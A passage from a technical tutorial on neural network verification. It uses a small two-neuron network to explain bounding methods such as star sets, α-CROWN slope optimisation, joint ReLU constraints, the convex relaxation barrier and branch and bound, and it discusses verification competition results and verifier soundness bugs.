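Many verifiers can return the input that produces their worst case. For star sets, this input is part of the solution of the linear program. In the two-neuron example, the program reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 0), with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, but the real network gives y = 2 there. This input is a spurious counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 but a real counterexample to y ≤ 1.9. Checking it takes only one run of the network and can catch a violation that the earlier search missed. The input is also a good place to start PGD.

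Boxes don't provide such an input, because no single input produces their worst case, h₁ = h₂ = 2.

A spurious candidate rules out only one input as a counterexample. If we use the linear program to find any point with y > 1.9, it may return the input (0, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1, which the triangles allow. The network's output at (0, 0) is 0, so the candidate is spurious, but y ≤ 1.9 is still false because another input violates it.

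We can also compare the relaxed values at the candidate with the true ones, but a single candidate can be misleading. At (1, 0), the two neurons contribute equally to the excess. If the solver returns the solution at (1, 1) instead, we could wrongly conclude that only the second neuron needs refining. It is safer to check several candidates before deciding which neuron to refine.

### Step 4: Bracket the true value

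The worst output found by the search is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the certified bound is an upper bound. In the example, the search found an output of 2 and star sets give an upper bound of 3, so the true maximum lies between 2 and 3. The property y ≤ 1.9 is therefore false, y ≤ 3.5 is true, and y ≤ 2.5 is still unknown.

A bracket is more useful than an unknown verdict alone. If its upper end is at most 3, someone who asked for y ≤ 2.5 but could accept y ≤ 3 already has the proof they need. If the worst output found is 2.49, a slightly better attack might well refute the claim, so it would be unwise to spend a week tightening the bounds before trying one.

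The gap can come from a weak attack, a coarse abstraction or both. In the example we know that 2 is the exact maximum, so the whole gap comes from the abstraction. On a large network we don't know the exact maximum, but we can strengthen the attack and tighten the abstraction in turn and see which bound changes.

We can also vary the size of the input set to find the range where the verdict is unknown. If both inputs range from −s to s, the largest output is 2s and the star-set bound is 3s. Star sets then prove y ≤ 2.5 for any s up to 0.83, and PGD can refute it for any s above 1.25. For an image classifier, these limits correspond to the largest pixel change that the verifier can certify and the smallest one that makes the network misclassify the image.

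### Step 5: Find where the precision goes

If the property still looks true, the next step is to find the layer where the bounds become loose. This usually starts with counting the unstable neurons in each layer, but the count includes neurons that appear unstable only because their intermediate bounds are too wide.

To tell the two kinds apart, we can record the values of each hidden neuron's input during the search and compare them with its computed bounds. For the two-neuron network with the extra neuron v = ReLU(y − 2.5), this gives:

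| Quantity | Values the search can reach | Box bounds | Star-set bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| y − 2.5, the input of v | −2.5 to −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 | −2.5 to 0.5 |

The bounds on z₁ and z₂ are exact, and each neuron is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, so tightening cannot make either one stable on this set. The loss of precision first appears at y, so it must come from how the verifier handles the two ReLUs or the sum that follows them.

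Both abstractions classify the neuron v as unstable, but the search has found only negative inputs for it, so tighter bounds might show that it is always off. That would amount to proving the original claim, y ≤ 2.5.

Comparing abstractions narrows down the cause further. Switching from boxes to zonotopes lowers the bound on y, but switching from zonotopes to star sets doesn't lower it again. The remaining excess therefore comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, which zonotopes and star sets both do. To prove y ≤ 2.5, we need a method that splits the ReLUs into cases or constrains them jointly.

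Unstable neurons are not always a sign that the function itself is complicated. A tool called ReLUSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network still computes the same function. We can do something similar by hand. On the small input set used earlier, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and z₁ between 0.25 and 1.25, the first neuron is always on. There we can replace h₁ with

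0.75 + ReLU(z₁ − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − z₁),

which always equals z₁. Both of the new neurons have inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, so both are unstable. If we do the same with h₂, the star-set bound on y rises from 2, which is exact, to 2.25, although no output has changed. In the competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple proved 28 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 96.

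### How common are unknown verdicts?

SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how often a single over-approximation is enough. The tool runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of CROWN's linear bounds, and then stops. Of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, it proved 544 properties and found 1,007 violations. α,β-CROWN, which also splits the problem into cases, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 violations, leaving about 6% of the questions without a correct verdict.

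These totals exaggerate the gap, because Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24. Their detailed tables list results for SuperSimple on only 16, perhaps because they leave out any tool that timed out on every question of a benchmark. Adding up the results on those 16 gives a fairer comparison:

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Violations, SuperSimple | Violations, α,β-CROWN |
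|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| Database and streaming systems | 194 | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 45 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 2,815 | 544 | 1,607 | 1,007 | 1,087 |

SuperSimple used a simple attack to find 93% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, which covers most of the false properties. It found only 34% as many proofs because its single over-approximation failed on most of the true ones.

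The 34% somewhat understates what SuperSimple can do. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude questions that plain CROWN can prove, so SuperSimple unsurprisingly proved nothing there. Without these two benchmarks, its share rises to 41%. It also ran without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN had one, so slower hardware, not looser bounds, may explain some of its failures. Without safeNLP, the 93% falls to 81%, mostly because of SoundnessBench.

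SuperSimple gave no verdict on about 1,250 of the 2,815 questions, or 44%. α,β-CROWN gave no verdict on about 120. If α,β-CROWN settled every question that SuperSimple did, then SuperSimple's open questions consist of about 1,063 true properties, 66 false ones and 121 that neither tool settled. The ratio of true to false properties is then 16 to 1, just above the ratio at which guessing "proved" would gain points on average under the competition's rules.

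This ratio won't necessarily hold for a new problem, because the odds depend on where the questions come from and how hard somebody has already looked for violations. On SoundnessBench, SuperSimple left 49 questions open. Other tools proved only three of the properties, 45 were false, and one remains unsettled.

### Borderline counterexamples

Sometimes the search finds an input that violates the property by less than the rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two programs that run the same network may produce slightly different outputs.

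Earlier editions of the competition dealt with this by relaxing all the conditions on a counterexample by a small tolerance. That changes the property being checked. The two-neuron network satisfies y ≤ 2 for every allowed input, but the input (1.00005, 0), which is slightly outside the allowed range, gives 2.0001. If the organisers accept it as a counterexample, one tool can "refute" a property that another tool has correctly proved, and both answers count as correct.

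The 2026 rules therefore allow the tolerance of 0.0001 only on the output, which the organisers compute with a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime. For the property y ≤ 2, a tool that submitted the input (1, 0), whose output is exactly 2, would get full points, and a tool that had proved it would also keep its points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the rule makes verdicts repeatable but can't guarantee they are mathematically right.

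In practice, a property with such a thin margin is fragile whichever way the rounding goes. Restating it with a slightly looser bound, such as y ≤ 2.01, usually gives a more useful answer than trying to settle the last decimal place.

### When "proved" is wrong

The competition's count of incorrect answers includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as wrong proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it submitted. All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect answers concern false properties in the benchmark built from logic formulas. Counterexamples in that benchmark must have inputs of exactly 0 or 1, so SuperSimple plausibly submitted inputs that were only close to those values, but the published tables don't show the type of error.

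α,β-CROWN's single error was most likely an invalid counterexample. It concerned a SoundnessBench question for which nobody produced a valid one, and under the rules an uncontradicted "proved" would have counted as correct.

Under that rule, nobody can catch a wrong proof unless somebody finds a counterexample. In 2023, a verifier called Marabou returned "proved" for every question in a benchmark of vision transformers. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. No tool found a violation in the same benchmark in 2026 either. One entrant, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. ACT's answers may all be right, but the competition had no way to check them.

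Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to close this gap. They know where the violations are, so any "proved" verdict on those questions must be wrong. They tested four verifiers and found wrong proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Marabou wrongly "proved" 19 of 20 properties of vision transformers and all 10 properties of one tanh network. Marabou's developers suspect the errors come from its connection to the external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

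α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, an operation that averages small patches of an image. They rely on the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. The library assumed that the patches never overlap and never leave gaps, and it silently produced wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Two verifiers agreed on a false result here because they shared code, so a second opinion is worth more from a tool that computes its bounds independently. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA as well, which makes it a poor check on α,β-CROWN.

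The values recorded in step 5 can expose some of these bugs. If any neuron takes a value outside its computed bounds, the bounds are unsound and no proof based on them can be trusted. ACT runs such a check automatically. In the two-neuron example, a tool that certified y ≤ 1.8 would fail this check as soon as PGD reached (1, 0). The check can miss bugs that affect only unsampled inputs, but it needs no second verifier and adds very little computation to the search.

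## Tightening the abstraction without splitting the problem

A verifier that returns "unknown" because its abstraction is too coarse can always split the problem into cases, but the number of cases may grow exponentially. Tightening the bounds on the whole problem first usually takes less computation. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most computation. In the two-neuron example, the goal is to prove the true claim y ≤ 2.5, but linear bounds and star sets can only prove y ≤ 3.

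### Recomputing the intermediate bounds

The first thing to check is how the tool computed its intermediate bounds. If it used boxes, backward substitution will often tighten them. The verifier treats a hidden neuron as if it were the output, substitutes back to the input, and uses the resulting bounds l and u to construct that neuron's relaxation. It has to work from the first layer to the last, because each layer's bounds depend on the relaxations in earlier layers. In a ReLU network, it can skip every neuron that the boxes already prove stable. A neuron in layer ten needs substitution through nine earlier layers, so total work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

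Linear programs give even tighter bounds, but each hidden neuron requires solving two of them. Many tools therefore use a faster method for the hidden layers and linear programming only for the output.

This remedy is promising when the computed bounds of hidden neurons are much wider than the range of values reached in the search for violations. For the extra neuron v = ReLU(y − 2.5), better intermediate bounds cut the certified maximum from 1.125 to 0.5. The certified maximum of y itself stays at 3 because the bounds on z₁ and z₂ are already exact.

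### Looking only where a violation could be

Intermediate bounds can be exact for the whole input set and still be wider than the proof requires. To prove y ≤ 2.5, we only have to rule out inputs with y > 2.5, and we can use the bounds we already have to narrow down where such inputs could be.

Backward substitution gave y ≤ x₁ + 2. An input that violates the claim must therefore have x₁ > 0.5, and we can discard the rest of the input set. On what remains, z₁ and z₂ each range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line of the relaxation becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and so

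y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

A violating input would need an output above 2.5, but no input in the remaining region can produce one above 2.4, so computing linear bounds twice proves the claim. Tighter claims take more rounds. For y ≤ 2.1, the first bound leaves x₁ > 0.1, and repeating the step raises that limit to about 0.62, 0.87 and 0.99 before the fourth recomputation completes the proof. For the false claim y ≤ 1.9, the process can never empty the region because the real counterexample (1, 0) always remains in it.

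Some current tools use similar methods. Ladner and colleagues report that CORA, a zonotope-based verifier, repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs to narrow its search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints in two ways. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input set and recomputes the relaxations, much as above. "Complete clipping" optimises each neuron's bounds directly under the constraints, without changing the input set.

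*Clip-and-Verify* also explains why this is not standard practice. Existing verifiers usually compute intermediate bounds once, at the start, and then concentrate on the final layer, because repeatedly updating the bounds for every hidden neuron would be too slow. As a result, they don't use information found later to tighten the hidden layers' bounds.

The two-neuron example has only two inputs, which makes the shrinking step look more effective than it would be on a larger problem. With 3,072 inputs, a condition such as "this weighted sum must exceed 0.5" hardly restricts any single input, since the others can make up the difference. Shrinking a box should therefore help most with networks that have few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five.

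### Optimising the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly keep one lower line for each unstable neuron, either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z. But any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is also valid. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, turned this freedom into the method now known as α-CROWN:

1. Choose a starting slope α for each unstable neuron, for example by CROWN's usual rule.
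2. Substitute backwards to get a certified bound on the output.
3. Compute how the bound changes with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains neural networks.
4. Move every slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, reset any that leave the range from 0 to 1, and return to step 2.

Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best one it has found.

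To see the effect, take the difference h₁ − h₂, whose true minimum is −2, at the input (1, −1). A lower bound on it needs the lower line of h₁ and the upper line of h₂:

h₁ − h₂ ≥ αz₁ − (z₂/2 + 1) = (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ − 1.

With α = 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −3. CROWN's rule might well pick this slope, because for l = −2 and u = 2 the two standard lines leave regions of equal area. For any α above ½ the bound is −2α − 1, so gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 lowers α by 0.2 per step. As α moves from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the bound rises from −3 to −2.6, −2.2 and −2. The last value is the exact answer, which every α from 0 to ½ gives.

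Proving y ≥ x₁ requires a slope of exactly ½ on both neurons, while proving y ≥ 0 requires a slope of 0 on both. A tool that checks several claims about one network should therefore optimise the slopes separately for each claim.

None of this helps prove y ≤ 2.5. An upper bound on h₁ + h₂ uses only the upper lines, which have no slope to adjust, so the bound stays at 3. In general, slope optimisation can help only if the bound uses the lower lines of some unstable neurons. The bound nearly always does in a deep network with weights of both signs, but you can check quickly by comparing CROWN with a linear program that uses the same intermediate bounds and full triangles. If the linear program gives no tighter bound, optimising the slopes won't either.

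That test works because of a result by Salman and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues build on. The slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program, so for fixed intermediate bounds the best slopes give exactly the linear program's answer. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but it can still do better than the linear program in practice because changing the slopes also changes the intermediate bounds. A linear program has to treat those bounds, l and u, as constants, since the problem would otherwise stop being linear.

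For example, suppose we add a neuron t = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) to the two-neuron network. The true range of h₁ − h₂ is −2 to 2, so the true maximum of t is 2. If the slopes all start at 1, the computed range is −3 to 3, and the upper line for t is t ≤ (h₁ − h₂ + 3)/2. A linear program built on these bounds limits h₁ − h₂ to at most 2, but it still uses the loose line, so its bound on t is 2.5. If slope optimisation first narrows the computed range to −2 to 2, the line becomes t ≤ (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 1, and the bound on t is exactly 2.

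Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger network. The initial linear program gave much tighter bounds than CROWN with its default slopes, but gradient ascent soon produced even tighter ones. A new linear program that started from the improved intermediate bounds was only slightly tighter than gradient ascent.

They put the method inside a verifier that also splits problems into cases, and compared it with an earlier verifier that chose its splits by the same basic rule but solved linear programs. On their easiest set of image-classification properties, both verifiers settled every property. The linear-programming verifier took 522.5 seconds per property on average and the new one took 11.9, although it went through 2,589 cases instead of 585. The new verifier was faster because it spent much less time on each case. Much of that speedup is due to hardware, since slope optimisation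 runs well on graphics processors and linear-programming solvers generally do not.

The 2026 winner α,β-CROWN uses this method to optimise intermediate and final bounds jointly.

### Moving to a more precise abstraction

A tool that supports several abstractions can try the next one when one fails. NNV starts with a relaxed form of star sets, which saves time by solving linear programs for only some of the neurons. If that fails, it uses a tighter form that first identifies the clearly stable neurons with zonotopes, then focuses the linear programs on the others. Its last step is exact analysis. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV adapts the starting point to the benchmark and may begin with exact analysis if the networks are small. The star-set tool nnenum also works through several levels of abstraction. Vibecheck, which finished second in 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets and α-CROWN-style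 slopes with an exact solver.

Switching to a more precise abstraction is worthwhile if the previous switch narrowed the range known to contain the true value. In the two-neuron example, star sets give no tighter an upper bound on y than zonotopes, so a tool that switches without checking for improvement would waste time on them.

Raising the precision everywhere is often wasteful, because a few neurons may cause most of the excess. A sensitivity score that multiplies the largest gap in each neuron's relaxation by its weight in the output takes little compute, but it can pick the wrong neuron. Suppose the output were h₁ + 0.1h₂. Both neurons have a largest gap of 1, so the first scores 1 and the second 0.1. The certified maximum is 2.1 and the true maximum is 2. Treating the first neuron exactly leaves the bound at 2.1, while treating the second exactly lowers it to 2. The abstraction's worst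 case is the input (1, 1), where the upper line for h₁ touches the ReLU and the line for h₂ is at its loosest. A score based on the gap at that input would pick the second neuron.

"Exactly" here means giving the neuron an on/off variable in a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. α,β-CROWN uses such programs for smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. The solver then splits cases internally, so this method falls between tightening the abstraction and splitting the problem.

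### Constraining neurons jointly

All the relaxations so far treat each ReLU separately. A joint constraint is an inequality that involves several of them at once, for example

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

We can check the inequality in the four on/off cases of the two-neuron network. If both neurons are on, the left side is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ ≤ 1. If only the first is on, the left side is x₁ + x₂, and x₂ ≤ 1. If only the second is on, it is x₁ − x₂, and −x₂ ≤ 1. If both are off, it is 0, and x₁ ≥ −1. The inequality holds in every case, so adding it to the linear program is sound. The upper bound on y drops from x₁ + 2 to x₁ + 1, so its largest value drops from 3 to 2. This is the exact maximum of y, and it proves y ≤ 2.5.

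The k-ReLU method, published in 2019, finds such inequalities automatically. It takes a group of up to k unstable neurons from one layer. As Roth explains, it computes extra bounds on combinations of their inputs, then maps these to constraints on their outputs. For the two-neuron example, the useful combinations are z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. These bounds confine (z₁, z₂) to a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The method then takes the piece of the diamond in each on/off case and encloses all the pieces in one convex region. The inequality above is one side of that region.

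The method would gain nothing without the bounds on combinations. If z₁ and z₂ could each take any value from −2 to 2 independently, both neurons could output 2 at once and the joint constraint would be false. Joint constraints therefore help when unstable neurons share inputs in a way that prevents them from all reaching their extremes together.

PRIMA, a successor to k-ReLU, approximates the enclosing regions instead of computing them exactly, and also handles activation functions other than ReLU. The main problem with all these methods is the amount of computation they require. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group requires a separate computation.

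**Cutting planes.** We can avoid generating most of these constraints by adding them only when needed. The verifier solves the relaxed problem, then searches for a valid inequality that the solution violates. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane because it cuts off the false solution. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed solutions at (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have h₁ + h₂ = 3, where the joint constraint allows only 2, so one cut removes both. α,β-CROWN uses GCP-CROWN, which builds cutting planes into bound propagation. Mao and colleagues point out that GCP-CROWN's constraints can link neurons in different layers, whereas those of k-ReLU and PRIMA stay within one layer.

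**More inputs instead of more neurons.** There is also a way to prove y ≤ 2.5 with constraints on one neuron at a time. The triangle relates h₁ to the sum z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ignores how that sum came about. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relate a neuron's output directly to all the inputs of its weighted sum. When those inputs range over a box, they derive the tightest possible convex region. Applied to the two-neuron example, their formula gives

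h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding the second and fourth gives y ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2, again the exact answer. The triangle's line for h₁ is the average of the first two inequalities, which is too weak to give this bound.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, from at most two for a neuron with two inputs to more than 1.8 million for one with 20. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore generate them as needed, as cutting planes. Given a relaxed solution, their algorithm finds an inequality that the solution violates, or shows that there is none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast version based on backward substitution verified more images than any method restricted to triangles could. Both this version and the full algorithm were competitive with k-ReLU, and in several cases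 certified more images.

This approach has a weakness in deeper layers, where a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons. Treating those inputs as a box discards any dependence between them. Even in the two-neuron example, the joint constraint is stronger for some claims. It implies y − x₁ ≤ 1, while the inequalities above allow y − x₁ = 2 at the input (0, 0).

**Constraining a few neurons jointly is often enough.** Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They start with DeepPoly. They score each unstable neuron by estimating how far the output could still range after a split on that neuron, then choose the highest-scoring neurons in the highest-scoring layer. The scoring rule was designed for choosing splits. They then build inequalities from sums and differences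 of the chosen neurons, with 4 combinations for a pair and 20 for a triple. They tighten each inequality by bounding it separately for each on/off case and keeping the weakest bound, which holds in every case.

In one example, DeepPoly narrowly fails to prove that the output of a small network never goes below 0, certifying a range of −0.15 to 40.1. Adding eight joint constraints on one pair of neurons tightens the range to 0.1 to 26.1, which proves the claim. A version that treats nearly all the neurons jointly uses twelve constraints and gets the same range.

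They tested the method in the verifier Marabou on robustness questions about handwritten digits, with a limit of nearly four hours per question. They used joint constraints only to tighten the initial bounds. Marabou then split the problem into cases as usual, using DeepPoly to compute the bounds. The table shows how many questions each version settled.

| Type of network | Questions | DeepPoly only | A few neurons jointly | Nearly all jointly |
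|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

About two thirds of the gain over DeepPoly comes from a single network, the second in the table, so the gain may not be as large on other networks. Constraining nearly all neurons was usually too slow to be useful, but on the network with multiplication and softmax it settled every question, seven more than the selective version. Plain DeepPoly was faster than either version on many easy questions, which is a good reason to try less computationally demanding remedies first.

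**Coupling a whole layer.** Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, can capture how pairs of neurons vary together. It is precise, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the problem size. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to derive a new linear bound that adds only one parameter per layer to ordinary bound propagation. The bound is designed for changes limited in Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), so the allowed values form a ball. Separate limits on each neuron instead form a box around the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* proves that its bound can be up to √n times tighter than the usual ones, and applies it to networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

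A joint constraint helps more if the verifier also updates the intermediate bounds that depend on it. In the earlier example, the neuron v = ReLU(y − 2.5) is followed by a multiplication by 10. Star sets certified a maximum output of 5, so the claim that the output stays below 4 was unknown. If the verifier adds the joint constraint but keeps the old range for v's input, −2.5 to 0.5, the upper line is v ≤ y/6. Since y is now at most 2, the output is at most 3.33, which proves the claim. If the verifier also recomputes the range, v's input is at most −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive and the output bound becomes 0, which is exact.

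### The single-neuron barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues examined how much verification could gain from the best possible relaxation that treats each neuron separately. For ReLU networks, this relaxation uses a triangle for every neuron and a linear program for every intermediate bound, and they solved it exactly. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time and covered several networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour images, including some trained to be robust.

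The perfected relaxation was only slightly better than a fast method from 2018. For each image, the smallest pixel change for which a PGD attack found a misclassification was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest change the relaxation could certify. The two-neuron example happens to be at the lower end of this range, since real violations of y ≤ 2.5 begin 1.5 times as far out as star sets can certify.

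Weak attacks could explain part of this gap. But where an exact verifier could compute the true share of images that can be misclassified, Salman and colleagues also compared it with the share that each method could not certify. The perfected relaxation didn't narrow that gap much either, so the relaxation causes a large part of the problem.

They also proved that a seemingly different approach has the same limit. It keeps each ReLU exact instead of relaxing it, and attaches a penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier, to every violation of the network's equations. For ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, the best bound it can give is exactly the same as with relaxation, even though it replaces nothing with a convex region.

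This limit is often called the single-neuron convex barrier. α-CROWN is still subject to it, since it outperforms only linear programs whose intermediate bounds are looser than they could be. The method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also handles one neuron at a time, but it overcomes the barrier because the barrier applies only to relaxations that relate a neuron's output to its own weighted sum alone.

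The barrier affects even the maximum of two numbers. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, a network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The largest output is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that triangles never give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function. k-ReLU also gives 1.5, because the network has only one unstable neuron and k-ReLU has no others to group it with. Constraints that involve both inputs, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, give exactly 1.

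### Why joint constraints also fall short

With enough joint constraints, the barrier disappears for networks with one hidden layer, which is why a single constraint settled the two-neuron example. Mao and colleagues prove that joint constraints do not remove the barrier for deeper networks, however many are used.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
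u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The network has two ReLU layers, because each absolute value is also a sum of ReLUs: |u − 1| = ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(1 − u).

If both u₁ and u₂ are positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If one of them is 0, the other can go up to 2. The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The true minimum of f over this shape is 1, reached at (1, 0), for example.

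The first layer maps the input (−1, −1) to the pair (2, 0) and the input (−1, 1) to (0, 2). Any convex relaxation of the layer must contain both pairs, so it must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The network never produces this pair, and maps the halfway input (−1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). But the formula for f gives 0 at (1, 1), so the certified lower bound is at most 0, and a true claim such as f ≥ 0.5 stays unknown. Relaxing more neurons of the layer together doesn't help, because even the tightest convex region contains (1, 1).

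The proof shows that the constraints on the second layer can't remove the false point. A layer-by-layer relaxation's description of the second layer has to cover every point that the first layer's description allows, so it can't exclude any of them. The certified minimum is therefore never better than the minimum of the second part of the network over the whole convex region around the first part's outputs.

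The error has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues give a construction in which the first layer bends a line of inputs into a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 1). The second part of the network measures the distance to (1, 0.5), which lies on the straight line between the ends of the path but not on the path. Increasing the weights of the second part can make the true minimum arbitrarily large while the certified minimum remains at most 0. Larger weights also widen the true output range, so this construction alone doesn't show that the error is large relative to that range. A further theorem shows that the certified range can be any number of times wider than the true range.

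Constraints that span several layers, as in GCP-CROWN, could link the two parts of this network and remove the false point. The proof prevents this by inserting enough layers that copy their input that no constraint reaches from the first part to the second. This works even if constraints can span 99% of the network's layers, since we can always add more copying layers. Only constraints that span the entire network avoid the problem, and computing the tightest ones amounts to solving the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result to sigmoid and tanh, and propose the name "universal convex barrier". The proofs are computer-checked in Lean.

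These results show that no convex relaxation, however strong, can replace case splitting altogether. They are worst-case results about networks built to defeat the method, so they don't show how often trained networks behave this way.

### Two ways past the barrier

One way out is to rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which joint constraints within each layer give exact bounds. Their construction adds a final stage that clips the output to its true range. In the example, f ranges from 1 to 2, and the clipped version is

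g = 1 + ReLU(f − 1) − ReLU(f − 2).

The function g equals f for every value f actually takes. The inputs of the two new ReLUs always differ by exactly 1, so their outputs differ by at least 0 and at most 1. A joint relaxation of the two ReLUs includes both of these linear inequalities, so it certifies that g lies between 1 and 2, even if it still allows f to be 0.

This is circular as a verification method, because we need the exact range of f to build g, and we may replace f by g only if we already know that f stays within that range. The theorem is more interesting for its implication that two networks can compute the same function yet differ in how tightly a given relaxation bounds them, which matters for network design. Computing the maximum of many numbers is an example that avoids the circularity. If the network compares two numbers at a time, constraints that treat one unstable neuron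 per layer together with all of that layer's inputs are enough for an exact bound. Mao and colleagues suggest training networks with joint relaxations in mind, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

The alternative is to partition the input set. Joint relaxations are exact on any part whose image remains convex after every layer, because there are then no false points to include. In the example, cutting the input square along the line where u₁ switches on raises the certified minimum from 0 to 0.5. A second cut, which divides the part where u₁ is on along the line where u₂ switches, raises it to 1, the true minimum.

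## Splitting the problem into cases

When no abstraction of the whole problem is tight enough, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each separately. If the property holds in every case, it holds for the whole input set. The standard method is branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2025 and 2026 combine it with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

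### The algorithm

Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, which at the start contains only the original problem.

1. Take a case from the list and compute a certified bound for it.
2. If the bound proves the property for this case, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the abstraction's worst-case input through the network. If that input violates the property, stop and return "violated".
4. If it doesn't, split the case in two and put both halves on the list.
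5. When the list is empty, return "proved". If time runs out first, return "timeout".

The bounds in step 1 can come from any abstraction. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the method as a divide-and-conquer strategy built around an off-the-shelf approximate verifier. The result is sound as long as the bounds are, because the cases together cover the whole input set. In step 4, the verifier can split either a neuron or an input range.

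### Splitting neurons

Splitting an unstable ReLU neuron creates two cases, one where its input z is at most 0 and one where z is at least 0. The neuron is always off in the first case and always on in the second, so neither case needs the triangle relaxation for it.

In the two-neuron example, linear bounds and star sets could only prove y ≤ 3, but the goal is y ≤ 2.5. Suppose we split the first neuron.

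- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. The case is closed.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, so y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This can still reach 3, at the input (1, 1).

The open case needs another split, on the second neuron. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. All three cases are now closed, which proves y ≤ 2.5 and in fact y ≤ 2. The exact method would have checked all four on/off combinations, but here a single bound covered both combinations in which the first neuron is off.

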